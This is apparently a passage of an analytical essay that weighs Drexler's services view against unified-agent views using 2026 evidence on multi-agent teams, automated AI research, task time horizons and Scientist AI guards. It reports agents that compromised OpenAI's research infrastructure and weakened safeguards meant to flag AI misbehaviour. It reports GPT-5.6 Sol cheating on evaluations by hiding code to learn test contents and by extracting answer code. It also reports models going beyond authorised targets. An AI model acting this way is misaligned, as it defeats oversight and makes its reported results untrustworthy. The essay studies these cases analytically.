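ARC Prize then began to report results for both kinds of scaffold. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, at a cost of $26,098, and 98.6% with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models, at a cost of $17,332. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% on ARC Prize's leaderboard in November 2026. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize as saying that this run used the adapted scaffold and that the model scored 70.3% with the standard one.

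A model in the standard scaffold is much like a relay of copies, because when it begins each move, the only trace of its earlier thinking is the notes it chose to leave. GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points lower this way and cost more to run. This is some of the best evidence for keeping a train of thought in one place, because the model and the games stayed the same. But it probably overstates how much a good team would lose, since OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. A model with more practice at writing notes for a successor might lose less.

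The effect is also a reason for caution about the other experiments, because thirty-six points is more than most of the studies gained from adding agents. If researchers give the single agent a scaffold that retains information poorly, the team may score higher simply because each helper has less information to retain.

### Teams made of copies

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Ngo distinguished three ways in which many parts might work together.

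| | Modular agent | System of services | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | All parts together, for one objective | Different services for different tasks | Members learn as individuals, and cooperation emerges |
| Abilities | Specialised modules | Specialised services | Each member is generally intelligent |
| Roles | Mostly fixed | Mostly fixed | Members can swap |
| Goals | Belong to the whole | Bounded by the task | Members may have large-scale goals of their own |

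Today's teams combine features of all three. Anthropic's helpers are general models and could exchange roles, like members of a collective, but each has a bounded task and stops when it finishes, like a service. Zhan and colleagues' system is closer to a collective. Every copy received the same instructions apart from an identity number, and the copies developed a division of labour as they worked. With 128 agents, members began to choose reviewers who had relevant experience. With 1,024, several specialised in merging other members' code, and when an attempt at a technical problem failed, another specialist could take over. Still, all of them had received the same six-hour goal from a user, and the experiment did not require them to have larger goals of their own.

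Some developers also train the coordination itself. Zhan and colleagues mention Kimi Agent Swarm, whose developers trained a lead agent to divide up tasks and schedule helpers. Training the helpers along with the lead agent, and rewarding only the final result, would produce something much closer to Ngo's modular agent. The team might look the same to a user, so whether it counts as services or as one agent could depend on training that outsiders can't see.

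A single model can also do some of what a team does. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) presents evidence for the internal debates that Evans and colleagues described. In its experiments, models first trained on reasoning written as a conversation improved considerably faster during reinforcement learning than models first trained on monologues. A single model may therefore get some of the benefit of a second opinion without having to summarise anything for another agent. But all sides of the model's internal debate share one context, so they are all exposed to any misleading web page it reads.

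### Coordination without conflicts of interest

The experiments mostly support Shah's reply to Dai, that sharing information takes effort even when everyone has the same aims. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested whether five copies of a small, older model could choose the right one of four candidates. The evidence they all had favoured a wrong candidate, so they had to pool the rest of the evidence, which was split among them, to find the right one. A single copy with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Five copies that each had part of it and debated were right 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. All five mentioned everything they had to contribute in only 6% of cases, even though they had the same aim and no reason to hide anything. A stronger model might do much better.

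Token use can also grow faster than the team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building an application each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book about software projects, which argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because they all have to keep one another informed. The extra token use does not come from conflicting interests, so shared aims would not prevent it.

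Giving agents the same goal may not remove conflicts, either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes groups of models that were all told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping each other. Groups using OpenAI's o3 earned 17% of the possible revenue, while groups using the weaker o3-mini earned 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing improved their performance, so part of the problem seems to have been willingness rather than skill. In Dai's example of the chip company and the robot maker, the saving depends on both sides reporting their true figures. Copies of a model like o3 might not do that unless their developers trained them to.

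Dai compared copies with people, but none of these experiments does. A company that assigned a thousand programmers to a six-hour project would probably get very little from most of them, whereas a thousand copies of GPT-5.6 Sol still did somewhat better than 128. Dai's idea of running divisions almost as separate companies fits the results of Samway and colleagues. When they let agents message one another during a job, helpers sent most of their messages to the lead agent and hardly any to each other, and the teams did no better than they had without messaging. A large AI organisation may therefore need less internal discussion than a human one, as long as somebody divides the work well at the start.

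## What is automating AI research

AI companies now delegate much of their research to agents and have begun to publish figures on how well the agents do it. These figures are the best available test of Drexler's central prediction that developers would automate AI research one task at a time, without any agent rewriting itself, before unified agents appeared.

### What each position predicts

Drexler and his critics did not write forecasts for 2026, but their arguments imply different answers to four questions.

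| Question | Services first | Unified agent first | Services first, agents later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which research tasks does AI take over first? | Those with clear inputs and results | Many at once, as a general learner improves | Simple ones whole, hard ones in parts |
| How specialised are the systems? | A separate tool for each kind of task | One system for nearly everything | Specialised parts that one system gradually replaces |
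| Who sets the direction? | People, who describe goals and judge results | The system, because people slow it down | People at first, later an overseer service |
| What does AI improve? | Other systems, which people test and release | Itself | Other systems first, later itself |

Human direction of research is weak evidence for the services view, because both sides expect people to stay in charge while AI is too weak to replace them. Suppose the chance that people would still be setting research priorities in late 2026 was 95% under the services view and 75% under the agent view. Finding people still in charge would multiply the odds in favour of services by 95/75, so someone who started at 50% would move only to about 56%. The degree of specialisation is a better test because the two views lead to different predictions about what developers already use.

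It is harder to judge what AI improves, because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) uses it for any process in which AI helps speed up the development of later AI. That is already happening, and it is close to what Drexler called recursive technology improvement. Neither definition requires a system to alter its own code or weights. The important difference between them is whether people still run the process.

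### What OpenAI means by "completed"

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

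The company also sorted its coding agents' output by type of work, using a list of research tasks from the group Epoch AI. The list runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the results. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January. Writing code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring training runs grew noticeably after that. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

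This looks very much like Drexler's picture, but OpenAI counted tokens. A decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while the code for a small experiment can take thousands of lines. Agents could therefore have more influence over planning than their token count suggests.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents complete the tasks researchers give them. EconoTimes reports that in October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

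"Completed" here means the agent succeeded without human intervention, as far as OpenAI can tell. In September the company said it used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks whose outcomes it couldn't determine. If clear outcomes are more common on easy tasks, this makes the agents look better than they are. The November comparison uses an updated method, and the task lengths are also estimates.

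OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. For example, if agents succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and half the tasks are easy, the overall rate is 45%. If researchers learn to delegate better, so that four fifths of the tasks are easy, the rate rises to 60% without any improvement in the agents. The overall rate could also understate improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

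The gap between monitoring and serving code fits the services view less well than it first appears to. Code for serving a model has clear inputs and results, and people can measure its speed and accuracy, so it seems a good candidate for early automation. The gap may exist because somebody can watch a training run without knowing much about the rest of the company's software, whereas new serving code has to fit a large existing system. If so, close connections between a task and other work hold agents back, which is nearer to Ngo's objection than to Drexler's account.

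Uneven performance across tasks also limits agents' ability to complete whole projects. If a project needed one monitoring task and one piece of serving code, and success at each was independent of the other, agents would complete both unaided only about 20% of the time. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

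Some services that people provide to AI researchers have already shrunk. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments were failing, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. By mid-August, the research organisation's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. In response to a hypothetical survey question in the November report, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents. That is a very high value for a tool, but it implies that researchers still want most of their colleagues.

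### What Anthropic means by "led"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public see how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

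Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and a model that rates a similar model's work may share its blind spots. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor these measures, which would help. Claude did the work under human supervision, so "led" here means that it did more than help but did not work alone. The headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, sensibly puts the verb in quotation marks. The percentage also does not show who chose the projects.

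Anthropic's 26% is a share of all its research and development, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that people chose to delegate, so the two figures are not comparable. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, for instance, agents would be completing 23% of all such tasks unaided.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject also got more work out of Claude per instruction, so their direction was contributing to the work. The users came from many occupations, though, and AI researchers may work differently.

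In the other study, which looked at research judgment, Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Research consists largely of such choices, so this improvement matters more for the dispute than the amount of code Claude writes. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding which project to spend the next six months on, and in each of these sessions somebody had already chosen the project.

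### Acceleration without autonomy

METR's outside assessment of Anthropic bears on whether AI research can speed up before an autonomous agent takes it over. The evaluators looked at internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The estimated acceleration falls from roughly 2 times to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

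METR found that most of the gain came from AI helping researchers. The website Globaia reports that AI working alone could not yet contribute anything highly significant to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra explains why with a simple model. The effective computing power behind an AI system is the physical computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Their growth rates therefore add:

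total growth = growth in computing power + growth in efficiency

If computing power and efficiency each contribute one unit of growth a year, the total is two. To double the total to four while computing power still contributes one, efficiency has to contribute three. If efficiency originally contributed two thirds of the growth, it would have to grow 2.5 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

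Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery is

discovery ∝ √(labour × experiments)

With the same supply of experiments, doubling the rate of research takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the figure for tripling to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Ten times as much labour here means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they would have to coordinate.

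Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but such reports have been hard to interpret. Earlier in 2026, employees reported that a model called Mythos made them about four times as productive. Anthropic said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which implies speeding up labour by a factor of about 40. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagreed and guessed that a factor of about five would be enough. Because these estimates differ so widely, a survey of researchers cannot establish how fast research is moving.

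Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In a securities filing in November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. If so, AI has dramatically accelerated its own development while people still direct the work. Drexler said this could happen. In the usual account of a unified agent, by contrast, the large acceleration begins once the agent takes over its own improvement.

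### One tool for nearly every task

Drexler was less successful in predicting the tools. He had pictured a separate system for each job, but OpenAI's researchers mostly use Codex, an agent built on the company's general models. OpenAI designed Codex for software development, but employees now use it much more widely. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that nearly everyone at the company used Codex, and that it had largely replaced ChatGPT for business use. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text with the two products in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as much.

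A lawyer and a machine learning researcher can therefore use the same agent. People who believe in a compact general learner would have expected this. It also explains why AI took on so many research tasks within about a year, since each new model improved on most of these tasks at once.

Some specialisation remains, but much of it is now in the instructions. Johnston and colleagues report that 26.6% of Codex users use "skills", which are reusable instructions for complex workflows. A research team could write one skill for checking a training run and another for cleaning a data set, and anyone could then use either. This would look to users like Drexler's catalogue of services, but adding an entry takes an afternoon of writing instead of a training run, and a better general model improves the whole catalogue.

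This makes the order of events less reassuring than it would be with specialised tools. A program that only tunes training runs can't take over directing a laboratory, however good it gets. A general model already contains a great deal of knowledge about research strategy, and its operator can ask it to plan as easily as to debug. It could direct a laboratory if its judgment is good enough and people let it make the decisions.

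### Choosing the agenda and carrying it through

Automated AI research would look more like the work of a unified agent than of separate services if one system both chose the research agenda and carried it out. If a company gave an AI system a year's supply of computing power and asked only for a better model, the system would choose lines of research, assign helpers, drop the ideas that failed, and decide which results went into the next training run. A strict reader of Drexler could still call this a service, because it has a budget and a deadline. That label would be much harder to defend if the new model then inherited the agenda and continued the work. The system as a whole would then contain most of the company's capacity for AI development and use it to transform itself, which closely matches Drexler's description of the agent he thought would come later.

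Smaller changes would be evidence for one view or the other. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. If agents begin to finish tasks lasting weeks without help and take on more of the planning, that would favour the agent view. If tasks grow much longer but people still choose them, Drexler's account would look stronger.

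People may keep choosing research directions for a while because those choices are hard to check. A failed program produces an error within minutes, but a bad research direction can waste months. Full-scale experiments also use scarce computing power, so senior researchers have to decide which few ideas to test. Agents can bring them better-tested proposals, but this speeds up research only as far as the senior researchers can keep up and the computing power allows. A company racing its competitors would then have a strong reason to let AI make some of those decisions too.

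People can also still interrupt the work. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted experiments with its Astra model, and the computing power used for them fell by 59.2% the following week. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. The research continued despite the restriction, which is what one would expect if people were directing it and could switch tools.

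But today's research agents, unlike the algorithms and components that Drexler considered safe to develop quickly, act on the world, or at least on the company's computers. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said two of its internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Those agents could affect how well people supervised them without changing their own weights.

### The automated researcher

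OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months after it announced the intern. It describes this as a system that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. The company says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI says the intern can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, yet in October agents completed only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both can be true, because an intern can get help and does not have to succeed every time. An automated researcher could likewise arrive on schedule and still fail at much of a researcher's job.

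Others expect more than OpenAI has promised. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, put the chance at over 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's finding that no observed bottleneck would stop progress from accelerating further. Redactions in METR's report make that finding hard for outsiders to test.

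A model that trained its successor from start to finish might still be following a plan that people had written. "Human supervision" could also mean different things. A scientist might choose every major experiment, or a manager might only read a monthly summary and approve more computing power. The AI would be a very capable research service in the first case, but would set the direction of the research in the second. The company could move from one arrangement to the other without changing the model.

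## Whether AI systems are given lasting goals and wide authority

A general model can do research, or almost any other job, without becoming a unified agent. To become one, it would also need a goal that outlasts the job and enough authority to pursue it. Developers could train such a goal into a model, perhaps by accident, or an owner could write one into its instructions. In 2019 Drexler argued that people had little practical reason to want a unified agent.

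### What an agent would add to services

Drexler disputed the common belief that the pursuit of useful AI must end in a self-improving agent. Some people hold this belief because they think AI that improves AI will almost unavoidably become such an agent, and he answered them with his account of recursive technology improvement. Others think an agent would be so valuable that nobody could resist building one. Drexler replied that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or disarming an opponent, and that services can do all of this. Curiosity and an old dream would still lead some people to build agents with open-ended goals, but he thought that stronger motives, such as military and economic competition, "do not in themselves call for such agents".

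A hotel chain that wants to fill more rooms can buy separate services to forecast demand, set prices and design advertisements. An agent with the lasting goal of filling rooms would need the same abilities and might bring in the same bookings. With services, the chain can also get pricing plans from two rival suppliers and pay someone else to look for flaws in both. Drexler thinks such checks could be weaker among unified agents, because those with the same knowledge and aims might all make the same choices.

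Part of Drexler's claim is true by definition. His comprehensive services include one that coordinates all the others behind a single interface, so a customer could get anything that a well-behaved agent would provide. He writes that anyone who expects more from an agent has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. But the definition doesn't settle whether coordinated services would be as fast or as cheap as an agent. The hotel chain might prefer an agent even if it could do nothing the services couldn't, because no manager would have to order each piece of work.

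The claim also depends on agents being hard to build. Drexler was weighing a small benefit against the difficulty and risk of building a system that modifies itself. Someone who already pays for a general model can now give it a standing instruction, a memory and a timer in an afternoon, so a slight convenience is reason enough to do it. The resulting agent would be much weaker than the one Drexler had in mind, because it could not rewrite itself, but it would have a lasting goal.

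### Removing people who add nothing

Ngo thinks ordinary companies could end up with a unified agent by cutting costs. In an example from *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, a company removes its chief executive, merges its AIs and sets an open-ended goal. A company could remove its chief executive without taking the other two steps.

Whether to remove the human reviewer depends largely on how reliable the AI is. Suppose an agent places 10,000 orders a year and each bad order costs $2,000. A reviewer costs $80,000 a year and catches 90% of the bad orders. If the agent gets 99% of orders right, there are 100 bad ones, and the reviewer prevents $180,000 in losses. If it gets 99.9% right, there are only 10, and the reviewer prevents $18,000 in losses. That is less than the reviewer costs, so the company has good reason to remove the reviewer.

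Rare disasters make a human reviewer more valuable. If a company has a one in a hundred chance each year of making a $20 million mistake, and the reviewer would catch it half the time, the reviewer saves an average of $100,000 a year from that risk alone. Companies should therefore remove people first from frequent decisions where mistakes cost little, and last from rare decisions where mistakes cost a lot. Strategic decisions are mostly of the second kind, which supports Drexler's view that boards can keep control of strategy.

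After removing the reviewer, the company could leave its AI services separate and connect them with ordinary software. It would gain from merging them only if they needed to share a lot of information. It could also avoid giving the AI an open-ended goal. Owners rarely tell a human executive just to maximise shareholder value. They set budgets, annual targets and limits on what the executive can sign, partly because they can't tell for years whether a strategy is working. The company would have the same reasons to limit an AI.

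Competition could still weaken these limits if a rival did better without them. Drexler writes that agents with open-ended goals, such as "money-maximizers", present "particularly difficult problems". Ngo thinks we shouldn't rely on global coordination to stop people from building such agents, because coordination is hard and humans are generally bad at it.

### What a growth model can show about demand

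In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, an analysis for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated how much a whole economy could gain if AI replaced people instead of assisting them. The analysis compares two extreme cases. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never fully replaces them. In "Agent World", AI can do their jobs, and more computing power provides more AI workers. In both cases, growth depends on new ideas, which depend on how much research gets done.

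Sytsma ran the model many times with different assumptions for the years 2025 to 2045. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make Agent World a little over twice as large as Tool World after 20 years. In Sytsma's runs it ended up between three and four times as large on average, presumably because a few runs with explosive growth raise the average. The gains were largest when AI made up at least 90% of the research workforce, with Agent World growing at least 25 points faster than Tool World by 2045.

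Much of the gap follows from how Sytsma set up the model, in which human population growth limits Tool World but not Agent World. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, in which agents were inefficient and short of computing power. The model also assumes that developers have solved the safety problems and that the economy can adopt agents without major transition costs. Sytsma presents the two worlds as boundary cases, not predictions.

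Agent World and Tool World also don't correspond to the two sides of this dispute. Drexler's services could do research without people and create further services, so they would belong in Agent World even if none had a lasting goal. The AI in Tool World is much weaker, adding only about 0.2 points to normal growth on average. The 3.8 points therefore measure the value of replacing people, which supports Ngo's argument about removing the executive, but they don't show that a company would gain by giving the replacement an open-ended goal. A growth model also can't show which kind of system will be easier to build, or whether the company that builds it would receive the gains.

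### Whether today's agents are still services

Today's agents usually stay within the three bounds in Drexler's definition of a service. In most of them, learning also happens separately from use, which Drexler expected but did not make part of the definition. But an owner can loosen each of these conditions.

| Condition | Usual practice | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | A user asks for a particular result | A standing instruction with no final result |
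| Bounded resources | The agent has a budget and access to certain accounts | Permission to acquire more money, computing power or access |
| Bounded time | The run stops when the task ends or a limit expires | Runs that renew themselves indefinitely |
| No learning in use | The weights stay fixed, though notes may persist | Continual training on the agent's own experience |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists tasks people can delegate, such as handling online forms, customer records and calendars, and installing software. On one test of computer use, the model took about 40 minutes per task. Jobs like these have a clear end, but they can require a lot of access while they last. An agent that fills in a tax return, for example, needs to see someone's finances. In some cases, then, agents have been given wide authority, but only for the length of a task.

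Limits on resources work only if the agent obeys them or other software enforces them. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

OpenAI has since tested whether models go beyond an authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This suggests that developers can train models to stay within limits. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and a perfect score doesn't rule out occasional overstepping. A model that oversteps 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent cases without overstepping.

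Memory makes the condition on learning harder to judge. A bookkeeping agent that saves notes can remember which suppliers send late invoices, although its weights never change. It can also carry a mistaken instruction from one month to the next. Drexler lists control over what a system retains as one advantage of services, and suggests restarting systems from a saved state. Persistent notes reduce this control, but people can still read and delete them, which is harder to do with what a network has learned in training.

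Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and Ngo worried that the notion of a service might be too fuzzy to apply to much more powerful AI. For example, suppose a shopkeeper gives an agent $5,000 a week to keep the shelves full as cheaply as possible, and each Monday a new run begins by reading last week's notes. Each weekly run is a service with a task, a budget and an end. But because the instruction has no end date and the notes connect the runs, together they also amount to an agent with a lasting, though narrow, goal.

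### How long a task agents can finish

How much people are willing to delegate depends partly on how well agents handle long jobs. METR's "time horizon" for an agent is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, at which it predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators run each task six times and fit a curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

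chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimates for the best public models in early 2026, which were about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. Those two figures imply that *b* is 2/3. On the same curve, the horizon would be 27 minutes at 90% success and 44 seconds at 99%.

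The last figure is only an illustration, because METR does not have enough very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately. But it shows why a company can learn little from a long 50% horizon about whether to remove a reviewer. In the orders example, that decision depended on the difference between 99% and 99.9%.

AI time horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and the forecast looked much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

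*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, a rate that gives tenfold growth in a year.

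The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every set of assumptions. But if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

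Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Agents seem to do much worse on real work than their test scores suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from test scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives Naam's real-work figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, so the tests implied about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google.

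METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas an employee's request may depend on last month's conversations or on code the agent has never seen. Some real requests may also be impossible as written, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Still, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar weakness when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and none met the standard it sets for employees. These results give most companies good reason to keep delegating short jobs and checking them.

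### Long tasks without lasting goals

In 2019, Shah observed that training methods produced only systems that planned over a limited period. He suggested that powerful reinforcement learning in a complex environment could change this. Developers have since moved partway towards that approach by training language models on problems whose answers a computer can check.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this training is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with a new research direction. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. An agent that is five times as fast can finish a 40-hour programming task in a working day, and its developers can run thousands of attempts in parallel. But a five-year business strategy still takes five years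 to succeed or fail. A simulation would be quicker, although the agent might learn to exploit the simulation's flaws. Shah's observation therefore largely applies to plans with distant results, but much less to difficult work that ends within days.

METR's new tests of judgment are consistent with this. Its researchers asked models to design AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. According to Faisal, the best model had nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR used only a few such tasks, so the results are weak evidence about how quickly judgment will improve.

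An AI that excelled at long-term planning would not necessarily have a lasting goal. METR says that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can act by itself. For instance, a thousand separate one-hour problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent could one day complete a job that takes people ten years, deliver the result and stop. A system can also pursue a lasting goal without planning, as a thermostat does when it keeps a house at the same temperature for decades.

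Researchers could test a model for a lasting goal by giving it one job, ending that job, and then assigning an unrelated one that offers a chance to advance the first. If the model took that chance without notes or instructions telling it to, it would have carried the goal over in its weights. METR's time horizons don't measure this. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to pass the task it was given, which is evidence of overreach within a task but not of a goal that lasts beyond it. The OpenAI agents that weakened safeguards are more worrying because weaker monitoring could also help later agents, but the incident doesn't establish that helping them was the aim.

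Training on long tasks might also produce habits that work like lasting goals. Keeping access to an account, protecting saved work and avoiding interruptions help with almost any week-long job. A model could learn to do these things in every setting, without aiming at any particular outcome. This would be a weaker kind of persistence than Bostrom feared, but an owner might find it almost as hard to correct.

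For now, the clearest examples of lasting goals are those people supply through instructions, notes and timers. The shopkeeper can change such a goal by editing a file and cancelling a payment card. This is much easier than removing a goal from a model's weights, but it works only while the shopkeeper controls the file and the card.

### Scientist AI

Some researchers want to build very capable AI without any goals. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories to explain data and estimate how likely statements are to be true. It would not choose actions to achieve an outcome. A laboratory could ask it which of two explanations for a disease was more likely, and people would decide what to do with the answer. The proposal is close to Karnofsky's tool, so Gwern's argument that an agent will eventually answer questions better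 also applies to it.

Scientist AI could also act as a guard for other systems. When an agent proposed an action, the guard would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the probability was too high. Suppose it allows any action with less than probability *p* of causing harm. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful result from *n* actions can approach

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

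If *p* is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for a service that takes 100 actions and 63% for an agent that takes 10,000. A threshold strict enough for a short job could be far too loose for an agent that runs for years. The guard would have to become stricter as the agent's work got longer, or evaluate whole plans instead of single steps.

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop this kind of AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026, LawZero had a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for its intended use. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes the system as a non-agentic AI that would watch, judge and block models already in use. In November, Be Giant still described it as something researchers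 were building. A safety case can show why a design should be safe without showing that the system will be as capable as the agents it has to judge.

Bengio's project could make it safer to give agents wide authority, and also more common. For example, a shopkeeper who now limits an agent to $5,000 a week might raise the limit to $50,000 if a trustworthy guard system checked every purchase.
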